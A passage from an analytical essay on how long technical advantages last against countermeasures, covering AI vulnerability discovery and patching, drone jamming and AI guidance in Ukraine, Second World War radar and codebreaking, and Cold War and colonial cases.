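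Those controls don't work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two such models released by June 2026 performed like leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The two open models were also cheaper to run. One long attack simulation cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with one open model and $1.19 with the other, although the cheapest model got less far.

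The institute warns that this gap doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jump in April 2026. Copying Mythos Preview could take longer than seven months. If it takes four to seven, defenders have little time to spare. Suppose they need two months to find a set of flaws and write the patches, and organisations then install those patches at the pace Verizon reported, with half of the remaining systems patched every 55 days. About 47 per cent of systems would still be unpatched if attackers got their own model after four months, and about 15 per cent if they got it after seven. The seven-month figure is probably too low, because a few organisations take much longer than this pace implies.

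The head start also does not stop attackers from learning about flaws from the patches, so it can make updated computers much safer but others less safe. Suppose a model can find 1,000 flaws in a program, and defenders use their head start to patch 800 of them. Attackers then get the same model and find a random 50 of the 1,000. About ten of those flaws would still work on a fully updated computer. All 50 would work on a computer that nobody has updated, and attackers could also study the patches to learn about other flaws.

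The example assumes that a program's flaws can run out. Curl's case suggests that they can, at least in a small, closely studied program, but the thousand flaws repaired in the Linux kernel in a month suggest that larger programs have a great many. Better design would help. Lohn points out that even a superhuman attacker would have fewer ways into software if its makers could mathematically prove parts of it secure.

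A stronger model can also find flaws that the last one missed, which restarts the search. Seven months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the institute's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of security tasks that models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Some organisations will still be installing fixes from one search when the next begins.

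Restrictions on AI models also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had requests refused by leading models, because finding a flaw to repair it looks much like finding one to exploit it. In August OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions. A small company without access to such programmes depends on others to find its flaws, and still has to install the patches itself.

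A head start therefore most helps organisations that can patch quickly, which were already the hardest to attack. The National Academies expect that limits on access will give defenders time but will not last. Defenders would benefit more from that time if they used it to speed up patch installation as well as to find more flaws.

### Organisations that patch late

Maschmeyer and Lohn both expect small organisations to be more exposed than large ones, at least at first. Small organisations can't afford round-the-clock security staff, and much of the infrastructure people depend on is no better prepared. Lohn thinks that cheap, expert-level AI could eventually let every organisation protect itself as well as the best-defended companies do now. Small organisations might become harder targets than large ones, because they have fewer systems to defend. That would require them to trust AI to change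 live systems, and Chismon says AI is not yet ready to do this unsupervised.

Careful organisations may patch late because they first test whether a patch will stop a program they need. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The update was meant to help detect new attacks rather than to repair a flaw, but its rapid release to so many machines caused the sort of disruption that an attacker might have wanted. Chismon observes that some company directors would see little difference between an attack that takes down their systems and a defensive mistake that does the same.

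Finding more flaws makes the problem worse, because updates with more repairs are more likely to break something. If each repair has a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking something a company relies on, an update with 300 repairs will do so about 26 per cent of the time. Large software makers now put hundreds of repairs in a single update. Testing them all before installation gives attackers more time to study the repairs, but installing them immediately may cause an outage.

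AI could reduce this conflict by testing patches faster. Installing patches on a few machines first would limit the damage from a bad one. The NCSC also advises organisations to connect fewer of their systems to the internet. An attacker must get past other defences to reach a system that is not connected, so its owner has more time to test a patch before installing it.

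## Drones and jamming in Ukraine

Engineers can copy new software onto a drone in minutes, but a factory has to make a new antenna or engine for each drone. Russia and Ukraine keep changing both the software and the hardware of their drones in response to each other, so their war is the best current evidence on contests that involve both. Most of the figures come from the two armies or from companies that sell to them, and the armies and the companies all have reasons to exaggerate.

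### How a jammer cuts the link

Many of the drones at the front are small FPV (first-person-view) models, which a pilot steers by radio while watching video from the drone's camera. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, so the drone can't pick out the pilot's commands. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from an American think tank, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers. It reports that Russian portable jammers protect valuable equipment out to 200 or 300 metres, while larger ones cover much wider areas.

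A small jammer can overpower a strong transmitter because it is closer to the drone. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, so noise from a jammer 250 metres from the drone arrives 1,600 times as strong as commands sent at equal power from 10 kilometres away. If the jammer had a hundredth of the transmitter's power, its noise would still arrive 16 times as strong. Hills and buildings may also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends. Pilots are therefore most likely to lose control in the last few hundred metres.

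Operators told CSIS that missions with cheap FPV drones usually succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and that even very skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time. Jamming, including frequent interference from Ukraine's own jammers, is only one reason for the failures. The video can also lag by two or three seconds, and targets move.

### New frequencies, then cable

The simplest reply to jamming is to change frequency. A jammer has to spread its power over every frequency it covers, so a drone that moves outside that band can get through until the jammer's crew adjusts. The X2, made by the American company Skydio, couldn't change frequency and performed badly in Ukraine from 2022. It used fixed frequencies because the US Army's requirements dated from wars against opponents who did little jamming. Over the next two years, Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times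 while developing a model that could resist jamming. Pilots were still trying to evade jammers by changing frequencies in late 2025, according to *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025).

A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable has no radio link to jam. It unreels the cable in flight, and the commands and video travel through the glass. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%: Ukraine’s National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* that Ukraine's National Guard now uses cable for 70 per cent of its drones, up from about a fifth. But the drone has to carry the spool, which leaves less capacity for explosives, and it can fly no farther than the cable reaches.

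### Software for the last stretch

The other way to reduce the effect of jamming near the target is to automate the final approach. The pilot flies the drone to the area and picks a target on the screen. Software on the drone then tracks the target from one video frame to the next and steers towards it. Typical systems can lock on from about 1 kilometre away, well outside a portable jammer's range, so losing the radio link after that matters much less.

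CSIS puts the success rate at 70 to 80 per cent with this guidance and 10 to 20 per cent without it, and says one or two drones can do work that used to take eight or nine. Breaking Defense (2025) repeated these numbers the day the study came out. The figures are estimates from people who make or use the drones, not results from a controlled trial. A drone counts as successful if it lands within a "reasonable radius" of the target, which may not be close enough to disable a tank. The best pilots achieve 30 to 50 per cent unaided, so the improvement over them is only about twofold, and the software probably helps beginners most.

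Few drones had this guidance at first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-equipped drones in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, found that both sides were adding limited machine learning to new drone models. A year later, according to Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026), pilots still flew the drones by hand and used neural networks only for the last stretch of the flight.

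Russia may have gone further with a drone called the V2U. Ukrainian technicians who examined captured V2Us found no remote-control equipment, but enough computing power to run recognition software. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that the V2U is probably fully autonomous, and says Russia has kept using it despite civilian casualties.

Onboard guidance makes jamming less useful, but defenders also use decoys and camouflage to confuse the recognition software. Its developers therefore have to keep retraining it on recent footage.

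### Satellite-guided weapons

Satellite signals are even easier to jam than a pilot's commands, because they travel about 20,000 kilometres and arrive extremely weak. In May 2024 The Washington Post published details from confidential Ukrainian assessments of American weapons.

| Weapon | Effect of Russian jamming | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Excalibur artillery shell | Over 50% hit their targets in early 2023, under 10% several months later | Ukraine stopped using it and the United States stopped supplying it |
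| JDAM guided bomb | Hit rate dropped within weeks of its introduction in February 2023; misses of 20 metres to 1.2 kilometres | Improved guidance in May, then a new low in July; over 60% hit for much of the year |
| HIMARS rockets | Misses of 15 metres or more | Drones attack known jammers before a launch |
| GBU-39 small bomb | Nearly 90% still hit | Ukraine kept using it |

The Excalibur figures come from direct observation of the strikes. Ukrainian troops fired far fewer shells later in the study and did not observe many of them, so the final rate is uncertain. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* describes leaked American documents that also suggest jamming affected the JDAM, so that case depends less on Ukrainian claims. One senior Ukrainian official called HIMARS "completely ineffective" by the war's second year, but the government still considered the rockets effective.

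Russia had the same problem with its Geran, a long-range attack drone based on the Iranian Shahed. Its engineers used antennas with several elements. By combining the signals from *n* elements, an antenna can cancel noise from *n* − 1 directions. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* (2026) reports that the number of elements rose from four in mid-2023 to 16 by March 2025. To overwhelm the newer antenna, Ukraine would need jammers in at least 16 directions instead of four.

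This progress stalled in 2024, when Ukraine's monthly interception rate for Gerans climbed from 77 per cent in February to 97 per cent in May. What appears to be a Russian technical report attributed this rise to a flaw in an eight-element antenna, though it is unclear whether Gerans were carrying that model. Gerans had a redesigned antenna by January 2025, eight months after the peak. Jamming remained useful even against the later antennas. In early 2026 a Ukrainian air force official claimed that jamming could stop nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks.

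Russia also improved the antennas on its glide bombs. The Ukrainian publication Texty.org.ua measured the effect by counting craters in satellite images, which gives better evidence than either army's claims. In one area in June 2025, it counted 704 craters, 285 of them outside open fields, where targets are more likely to be. Random bombing would have left about 218 there, so the ratio of actual to expected craters was 1.3. In another area between May and July 2026, the ratio ranged from nearly 2 to 3.5, according to Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026). The journalists did not know the intended targets, and a change in what Russia chose to bomb could also have raised the ratio. The ratio fell slightly over those three months, which the journalists thought might be a sign that Ukrainian jamming was adapting.

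Other weapons rely less on satellites. Storm Shadow, a British cruise missile, compares the ground below it with a stored map. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that some Gerans now navigate similarly, using stored images of the terrain. In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, a Ukrainian adviser says that Ukrainian jamming over Kyiv stops Gerans that depend on satellites or radio, but that autonomous ones still hit the city.

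### Nets, guns and interceptor drones

Defenders have to block or destroy a drone that nobody can jam. Nets over supply roads catch small drones whether a pilot or software steers them. Soldiers also shoot drones down, and Ukraine sends cheap interceptor drones after Russia's Gerans. A Geran costs about $35,000 and hits its target less than 10 per cent of the time, according to CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes*, which used Ukrainian air force data. Each hit therefore costs Russia more than $350,000 in drones. That can still be worthwhile for Russia if Ukraine has to fire expensive missiles at the rest, so cheap interceptors are essential to Ukraine's defence.

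In 2025 Russia began arming some Gerans with air-to-air missiles, and within four months it was also fitting decoy missiles. Its other response, begun earlier, was to make the drones faster. A jet engine roughly doubled the Geran's top speed to 300 miles an hour, which would cut the time it takes to cross a 20-mile defended zone from eight minutes to four. *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (Vivdych, 2026) describes the jets as a threat mainly to this cheap layer of the defence.

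Increasing the drones' speed took Russia longer than adding an antenna. It was using an Iranian jet-powered version by January 2024 and later built its own, but the old airframe was too weak for the forces involved. The stronger Geran-4 appeared only in 2026, and Russia had to reorganise its production lines to make it.

In early October 2026 nearly half of Russia's jet-powered drones were getting through, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's war leadership sets new electronic warfare tasks*. *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026) notes that by December Ukraine's General Staff was reporting that it intercepted 77.4 per cent of them, up from between 50 and 60 per cent in the summer. If that is right, Russia has to launch about twice as many to get the same number through. Interruptions to Starlink, an American satellite internet service, threaten this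 improvement, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026).

### Which steps AI has shortened

Developing a countermeasure to a new technology in Ukraine takes six weeks on average, according to *Drone warfare is evolving faster than armies can adapt, experts warn* (Blais, 2026). Getting it to work at scale often takes longer. The hit rate of JDAMs with improved guidance fell to a new low after about two months. The jet-powered Gerans kept much of their advantage for several months and have not lost all of it.

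AI has helped most with noticing, diagnosis and software design. Ukrainian programs search intercepted Russian messages and recordings for useful intelligence. CSIS says they replace 99 per cent of the human labour but does not explain how this was measured, and less labour does not always mean a faster answer. Ukrainian developers also train small recognition models on small sets of images, so they can update the models quickly and run them on cheap chips.

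Fitting the hardware is slower. One company's guidance kit is the size of a bar of soap, but adapting it to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month because engineers have to adjust each design by hand.

A soldier can learn to use automatic targeting in half an hour to a day. But someone still has to fly the FPV drone to the target area by hand, which takes much more practice.

Software also cannot replace missing parts. China has banned sales of key drone components to Ukraine. Nearly all Ukrainian drones relied on Chinese components in the war's first year, but the share fell to about 38 per cent by 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*. Russia also relies on foreign components. Among 705 AI-related components that CSIS identified in Russian drones, American companies had supplied 57 per cent of the processors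 and 69 per cent of the memory, despite sanctions. Both countries have still produced very large numbers of drones. Ukrainian intelligence estimated that Russia could make up to 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, according to National Security Journal.

### How the two sides learn

In Ukraine, soldiers often deal directly with the people who make their drones. Companies collect complaints from new pilots, train software on combat footage, and send back revised versions. Many firms sell a single function, such as target recognition, that works on several types of drone, so a unit can adopt an improvement without waiting for a new drone.

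Russia also relies on volunteers and small workshops for many of its ideas. The state waits to see what works in combat, then pays to standardise and mass-produce it. Private drone schools spread the results quickly because they add new models to their courses and pass pilots' comments back to the engineers.

Russia took about 19 months to fit mobile-phone modems to almost all its Geran drones. In the first trial, in November 2023, somebody taped a modem to a drone's tail fin. A standard version was in use by early 2025, and almost every Geran carried one by June. Russia was much faster with its next system, which lets drones relay signals to one another. It appeared in the summer of 2025 and was on every type of Geran by early 2026. So Russia is not always slow to adopt new equipment, and it can fit a very large number of drones with a design once it has chosen one.

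CSIS says Russia makes such changes in weeks. One of its examples is a Geran that Ukraine shot down on 15 October 2025, a week after a factory installed its satellite receiver. That interval shows how quickly Russia gets finished drones to the front, but not how long the receiver took to design.

There is some evidence from American weapons that organisation affects response time. Ukraine reported jamming problems with the JDAM guided bomb and the Excalibur guided artillery shell. The JDAM received improved guidance about three months after its introduction, while a Ukrainian official said feedback on Excalibur got no response. Ukrainian officials blamed bureaucracy and wanted direct contact with manufacturers. A senior American official rejected this and said solutions sometimes arrived within hours or days, but gave no examples. Part of the difference may be technical, since a guided shell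 has less room for new electronics than a bomb and must survive being fired from a gun.

An opponent can copy a good design even when its developers work closely with users. According to CSIS, either side can copy the other's hardware within weeks, so Ukrainian companies encrypt their software. Encryption makes it harder for Russia to learn from a captured drone, but Russian engineers can still develop their own guidance systems.

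### What the leads have gained on the ground

The strongest evidence that drones can help win territory comes from 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations credits Ukraine's larger drone operations with much of its success in retaking 78 square miles (about 200 square kilometres) in five days in February. Ukraine was also using drones to hit supply routes 30 to 100 kilometres behind the front, and made further gains that spring. NV's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026) reports that by 1 November the Institute for the Study of War judged that Russia had lost the initiative across the whole front.

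Counts of territory gained and lost in November differ. The Institute for the Study of War put Russia's net gain at just under 20 square kilometres (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026, *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*). *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* (Костенко, 2026) instead reports that Ukraine regained 88 square kilometres, in Russia's fourth month of net losses that year. For the last week of the month, *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026) records a sixth consecutive net loss for Russia but no Ukrainian gains.

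By any of these counts, the changes are small for a country of about 600,000 square kilometres. Ukraine's drones have probably helped to stop the Russian advance, which is valuable to a defender with fewer soldiers, though Russia has also been struggling to recruit enough troops. Neither side has used a technical lead to break through the front and keep advancing.

The more lasting effect has been to make the area around the front deadlier for both armies. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes 75 to 85 per cent of casualties there to drones. Ukraine's General Staff estimated that 68,104 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded in November. Even using the count of Russia's net territorial gain that is less favourable to Ukraine, that would be more than 3,400 for each square kilometre. Russia has had to disperse its forces, and some roads it had used since 2022 are now impassable.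 Ukrainian troops face similar dangers, so they increasingly attack and bring up supplies at night, in bad weather or under trees to avoid being spotted by Russian drones.

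## How long the leads lasted, and why they differed

Most technical leads in Ukraine have lasted weeks or months, while the US Navy could find Soviet submarines by sound for about twenty years. The table lists the contests roughly by how long an effective response took. A dash marks a gap in the evidence.

| Measure | Time until the opponent recognised it | Time until a countermeasure worked | Effect that remained | What ended the contest |
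|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window foil over Germany, July 1943 | 1 day | 3 days for a first version, 5 weeks over Berlin | 13 to 24% fewer bombers lost, until mid-November | New radar wavelengths, then the collapse of the German defences |
| German acoustic torpedo, 1943 | – | 16 days | – | – |
| JDAM guided bomb in Ukraine, February 2023 | – | Weeks | Over 60% hit for much of the year, after new guidance | Unfinished |
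| Excalibur shell in Ukraine, early 2023 | – | Several months | Hits fell from over 50% to under 10% | Ukraine stopped using it |
| Metre-wave radar with searchlight, June 1942 | Under 3 months | 3 to 6 months | About a quarter of the search rate | 10-centimetre radar replaced it |
| McColo shutdown, November 2008 | – | About 4 months | None, by volume of spam | Spam returned to its old level |
| SA-2 missile over North Vietnam, July 1965 | – | 5 months to the first successful Wild Weasel attack | A third to a half of the hits per missile by 1967 | The American bombing stopped |
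| 10-centimetre radar, early 1943 | 6 to 7 months | At least a year | At least 31% of night sightings | The Schnorchel |
| German reading of the convoy cipher | – | At least 16 months | Very little | A new cipher |
| British reading of naval Enigma, from 1941 | Never | None that lasted; blackouts of 10 months and 9 days | Nearly all U-boat traffic by autumn 1943 | The end of the war |
| Secret software flaws, 2002–2016 | 6.9 years on average | Once public, about 55 days to fix half | 8% unfixed after a year | A patch for each flaw |
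| Sonar detection of Soviet submarines, from about 1960 | Disputed | About 20 years | Missile submarines stayed near home | Quieter submarines |

The Soviet response to sonar took about 450 times as long as the Allied response to the acoustic torpedo. The effects that remained after the countermeasures are harder to compare, because some are measured as a share of sightings and others as a share of hits. Still, few of the countermeasures removed the whole effect. In *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures*, Sternhell and Thorndike drew from the radar war the general rule that even a countermeasure that is excellent in theory rarely works widely and well enough to justify abandoning the weapon it opposes. Excalibur is the clearest exception in the table.

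### Noticing and diagnosis

Using some measures reveals them to the opponent. Window filled German radar screens on its first night, and the strips then fell to the ground, where anyone could pick them up. Codebreaking leaves no such sign. This difference probably explains more of the variation in the table than any other, since nearly all the leads that opponents were slow to notice lasted more than a year.

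American stealth aircraft are an exception. According to The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the American lead in stealth lasted some thirty years, although the physics was public and foreign engineers had a wreck to study. The article argues that China lacked industrial skill rather than information. Every part of a stealth fighter must be nearly perfect, including parts unrelated to stealth. A 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure, for example, is too high for an aircraft with only one engine.

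Correct diagnosis also matters. The German navy misdiagnosed its problem and wasted a summer on infrared paint and radiating receivers. But a victim can sometimes fix a problem he has misunderstood. According to Cipher Machines and Cryptology, a website on the history of codes, poor results at sea made Dönitz suspicious in 1941. German intelligence assured him that nobody could break Enigma, but he insisted on tightening its security. The four-rotor machine that followed kept the British from reading its messages for ten months.

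Erskine notes in *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)* that Bletchley Park had worked out the wiring of the new machine's fourth rotor by December 1941, two months before the Atlantic U-boats began using it. The wiring was not enough without the new weather codebook, which three British sailors took from a sinking submarine. Two of them drowned. Erskine thinks that without the codebook, Bletchley could not have broken the cipher before faster machines arrived in June 1943, if then. That would have extended the blackout from ten months to at least sixteen, a difference that depended on one capture rather than on anything about ciphers in general.

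### What has to change, and who has to change it

Countermeasures in software should be faster than those that need a new fleet, and at the extremes they are. A mail provider can retrain its spam filter in hours, while a navy needs decades to replace its submarines.

The rule does not hold for the cases in between. The American government did not withdraw the DES cipher until seven years after a machine had publicly broken it, and thousands of organisations leave known software flaws unpatched for months. The most effective German answer to airborne radar in 1943, however, needed no equipment. Dönitz ordered his boats to stay submerged, and the aircraft's search rate fell by four-fifths within a month.

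The number of people who must act separately explains several of these exceptions. One admiral could give an order to every U-boat, but each organisation has to install its own patches, and every Allied ship needed the new codebook. The Soviet Navy had central control but still had to wait for the shipyards.

### Physics, mathematics and the next measure

The U-boat's receiver had a physical advantage over the aircraft's radar. Yet radar remained useful against U-boats with the Naxos receiver, partly because the receivers were fragile and crews did not trust them. A cipher's designer has an even stronger mathematical advantage, but attackers still broke Enigma and SIKE by finding shortcuts. Physical and mathematical laws determine what a perfect response could achieve, but they are much less useful for predicting how soon anyone will achieve it.

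A holder can also stay ahead of countermeasures by having another measure ready, though the new measure may be useless if the opponent stops presenting the kind of target it was built for. The Allies brought in 10-centimetre radar within months of the Metox receiver, and Sternhell and Thorndike report that they were already developing 3-centimetre sets before Naxos appeared. The Schnorchel then made the wavelength almost irrelevant because it left so little above the water to detect.

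The submarine contest is an exception for a different reason. The Soviet Navy responded so slowly that the US Navy kept its lead for two decades without needing a new method every few months.

A dozen cases are too few to separate the effects of five factors that often occur together. They do suggest that slow recognition, or a response that takes a lot of resources, can produce a long lead on its own. The shortest leads ended when the opponent recognised the measure quickly and could counter it by giving an order or using something they had already prepared.

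### Horowitz on the cost of copying

The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains the pace of imitation with what he calls adoption-capacity theory. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes to adopt and how far an armed force must reorganise to use it. If few others can meet those requirements, the first adopter keeps its lead. He expects hardware to spread more slowly than software, and purely military technology more slowly than technology with a commercial market. Railways, for example, spread quickly because merchants wanted them, so no army could keep an advantage in railways for long.

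Aircraft carriers show why organisation matters as well as money. Britain invented the carrier in 1918, but its navy valued battleships above all and at first used carriers mainly to launch spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to battleships, and they turned the carrier into a floating airfield that could attack on its own. The Soviet Union tried for decades to copy this and failed.

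But an innovation that is hard to copy may still be easy to counter. A review of Horowitz's book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) quotes his finding that most countries would much rather oppose carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles than build their own. The high cost of imitation protected the American monopoly on carrier warfare, but it also pushed other countries towards countermeasures.

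The book also describes a first mover that weakened its own position. Britain's 1906 battleship Dreadnought was so much better than earlier battleships that it made existing fleets obsolete, including Britain's, which was the largest. Germany had less to replace, and it gained ground after a period of inferiority.

Horowitz's evidence on organisation is weaker than his evidence on cost. He extended the theory to suicide bombing and argued that older, more established groups, such as the Provisional IRA, were too inflexible to adopt the tactic. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum on international history and security, object that he measured a group's flexibility by its age, and think its size would be a better measure.

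Cost may also matter more now than it did in the age of the dreadnought. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that weapons have become so complex that they are harder to imitate than they used to be, even with espionage. This challenges the usual assumption that latecomers can catch up cheaply by using the leader's research. If they are right, leads based on complex hardware may increasingly end through countermeasures rather than imitation.

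### The timing of insurgent attacks

The physicist Neil Johnson tried to measure adaptation across many contests at once. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011) reported in the journal Science that the time between an insurgent group's early fatal attacks helps to predict the pace of later ones. Their preprint, *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, covers Afghanistan and Iraq province by province. It counts the days on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier, and fits the intervals between those days to the formula

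*τₙ* = *τ*₁ × *n*⁻ᵇ

where *τ*₁ is the first interval, *τₙ* is the *n*th, and *b* is the rate of escalation. If the first interval is 100 days and *b* is 0, the 25th is also 100 days. It is 20 days if *b* is 0.5 and 4 days if *b* is 1.

Johnson and colleagues interpret *b* as the outcome of a race in which the insurgents' lead grows when they adapt and shrinks when the coalition counters them. A larger lead means more frequent deaths. If the coalition countered every advance immediately, *b* would be about 0. If it countered nothing, the lead would grow steadily and *b* would be 1. If each step was equally likely to help either side, like a series of coin tosses, the typical size of the lead would grow with the square root of the number of steps, which gives *b* = 0.5. The provinces' values were spread around 0.5.

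A long lead in the table can be partly luck. In the coin-toss model, one side is typically about ten steps ahead after 100 tosses, although neither side has any advantage.

The study is weak evidence about countermeasures, though. The model allows any value of *b* from zero up, so the observed spread hardly tests it. Only about half the provinces had enough fatal days to analyse. Under the model, the rest had too few because the coalition was ahead there, but some may simply have seen little fighting.

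The study's most striking result was that provinces with a long first interval escalated faster, along a nearly straight line:

*b* = 0.91 × log₁₀ *τ*₁ − 1.25

Equivalently, the fitted curves all pass close to one point, an interval of about 24 days at around the 13th fatal day. Random scatter could produce some of this pattern, because a fitted curve that starts too high has to fall more steeply to meet the rest of the data.

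Clauset and Gleditsch offer a simpler explanation for escalation, one that needs no race between measures and countermeasures. In *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009), they argue that groups grow as they carry out attacks, and that bigger groups attack more often. But *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) points out that Clauset's model allows only *b* = 1, and many of Johnson's provinces had values well below that.

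Neither model can explain why one lead outlasts another. A sceptical blog post, *Predicting insurgent attacks with power laws, oh my*, quotes the Science paper's statement that its theory "does not require knowledge of specific adaptation or counteradaptation mechanisms". Foil strips and quiet submarines differ in those mechanisms.

### Contests missing from the table

Almost every contest in the table is well known because both sides lasted long enough to respond to each other several times. If a measure wins the war before the other side counters it, there is no response time to record. France, for example, was defeated in six weeks, so historians can say only that it had found no answer to the German attack by then.

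Leaving such cases out makes responses look faster than they are. Suppose opponents answer four leads after 1, 2, 3 and 6 months, an average of 3 months. The holders of two other leads win their wars after 2 months each, before any answer. If the chance of an answer is the same every month, the best estimate of the average response time is the total number of months without an answer divided by the number of answers, which is 16 ÷ 4, or 4 months. Adding one secret lead that runs for ten years without the victim noticing raises the estimate to 34 months.

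Leads of that last kind are the hardest to count. The British government kept its success against Enigma secret until the 1970s. If it had never revealed the secret, radar would seem to have largely decided the Battle of the Atlantic. Other such successes may still be secret.

There is also an opposite bias, because when an opponent is fully prepared for a measure, its owner may never use it, or it may achieve so little that nobody writes its history. Including such failures would shorten the average lead. There is no good way to tell which omission affects the average more.

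The cases also overlap. Six of the twelve come from the Second World War, and five of those from the war at sea, where radar, codebreaking and torpedoes affected one another. Nearly all the military cases are between industrial states or their suppliers. Colonial wars and the early atomic age test whether countermeasures still limit an advantage when one side is much weaker or the measure is much stronger.

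### Machine guns in colonial wars

At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army lost 48 dead and killed more than 11,000 Mahdists. The army had artillery, modern rifles and gunboats on the Nile as well as six Maxim machine guns, so Bingham (2022) oversimplifies by crediting the result to the Maxims. The National Interest's *Automatic Weapons Revolutionized Colonial Warfare* puts the Mahdist dead at 12,000, with another 13,000 wounded, and says few attackers got within fifty yards of the British.

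The Mahdists could see what was killing them, but they lacked the factories to make such weapons and the access to buy enough of them, and a battle that lasted one morning left no time to learn. Opponents who could buy modern arms did better. Ethiopia, which had imported rifles and artillery, defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. In the Second Boer War, which began a year after Omdurman, both sides had Maxim guns. Horowitz notes that the machine gun helped the attacker when only one side had it, but contributed to the stalemate of the First World War once both sides did.

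People without machine guns could avoid open battle. 1914-1918-online's *Colonial Policy, Colonial Conflicts and War before 1914* describes a colonial state that could not enforce its monopoly on violence much beyond the coast and its administrative centres. In Africa, colonial troops on expeditions inland often fired their Maxims simply to impress the local population. Avoiding battle limited the conquerors' daily control, but it seldom preserved a country's independence. These wars are strong evidence against any general claim that an opponent will adapt in time, though the claim is much more likely to hold for opponents who can make or buy comparable weapons.

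### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949. Japan had no countermeasure against them. It announced its surrender nine days after the bombing of Hiroshima, although blockade, conventional bombing and the Soviet declaration of war had also brought it close to defeat.

The same lead gained much less against the Soviet Union. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, Paul Avey's study of the monopoly, shows that the American force was small at first.

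| Year | American nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 American bombers could carry the atomic bomb, and they needed foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. A team of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a simulated attack later that year, every crew missed, typically by 10,100 feet, which was too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to destroy the target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* describes a plan to drop 196 atomic bombs on 20 Soviet cities, drawn up by planners who did not know that the United States had only nine.

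The Soviet Union already had a large army to set against the bomb. It had an estimated 175 divisions, and American planners expected it to overrun continental Europe in about six months, or as little as two by some estimates. They assumed that an atomic campaign would be slow and could not win the war by itself. The army made using the bomb riskier, although it was not a countermeasure in the technical sense because it did not make the bomb less destructive.

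The monopoly did affect Soviet behaviour. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, he left the air routes open, and Soviet officers kept helping to manage the flights that were defeating the blockade. They could have jammed the airlift's radar but did not. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 rather than escalate. Avey attributes this caution partly to fear of atomic attack, but acknowledges there is little direct evidence of how Soviet leaders weighed that risk during the crisis.

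American leaders also held back from attacking the Soviet Union. The historian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war, meaning an attack before the Soviets could threaten the United States, was widespread in the armed forces after 1945. But striking first offended a powerful American ideal, and those who favoured it often said so only in cryptic terms.

Stalin had meanwhile told his scientists to build an atomic bomb because it would "remove the great danger from us". They tested one in August 1949, twenty months after the Soviet government's target date but years before American intelligence expected it. The test ended the American monopoly, but the United States still had far more bombs.

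Even when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union, because its arsenal was small, the Soviet army was large and American leaders were unwilling to strike first. Supporters of the view that countermeasures cap an advantage can cite this case, but the Soviet Union never found a way to blunt the bomb itself. A country with several hundred deliverable bombs in 1946, and leaders ready to use them, might have gained far more before the Soviet Union could respond.

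## What happens when AI speeds up both sides

Two opponents can get the same AI at the same time and still gain unequally from it, because AI speeds up diagnosis and design much more than it speeds up building aircraft or installing patches. A side whose work is mostly diagnosis and design therefore gains more than one that mostly builds and installs.

### How much of the time a measure goes unanswered

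Suppose an attacker brings out a new measure at regular intervals, and the defender starts working on an answer as soon as each one appears. The share of time in which the attacker has an uncountered measure is

share = response time ÷ renewal interval

up to a maximum of 1, when the lead never ends. If the defender takes 6 months to respond and the attacker takes 12 months to bring out each measure, the attacker has a lead 50 per cent of the time.

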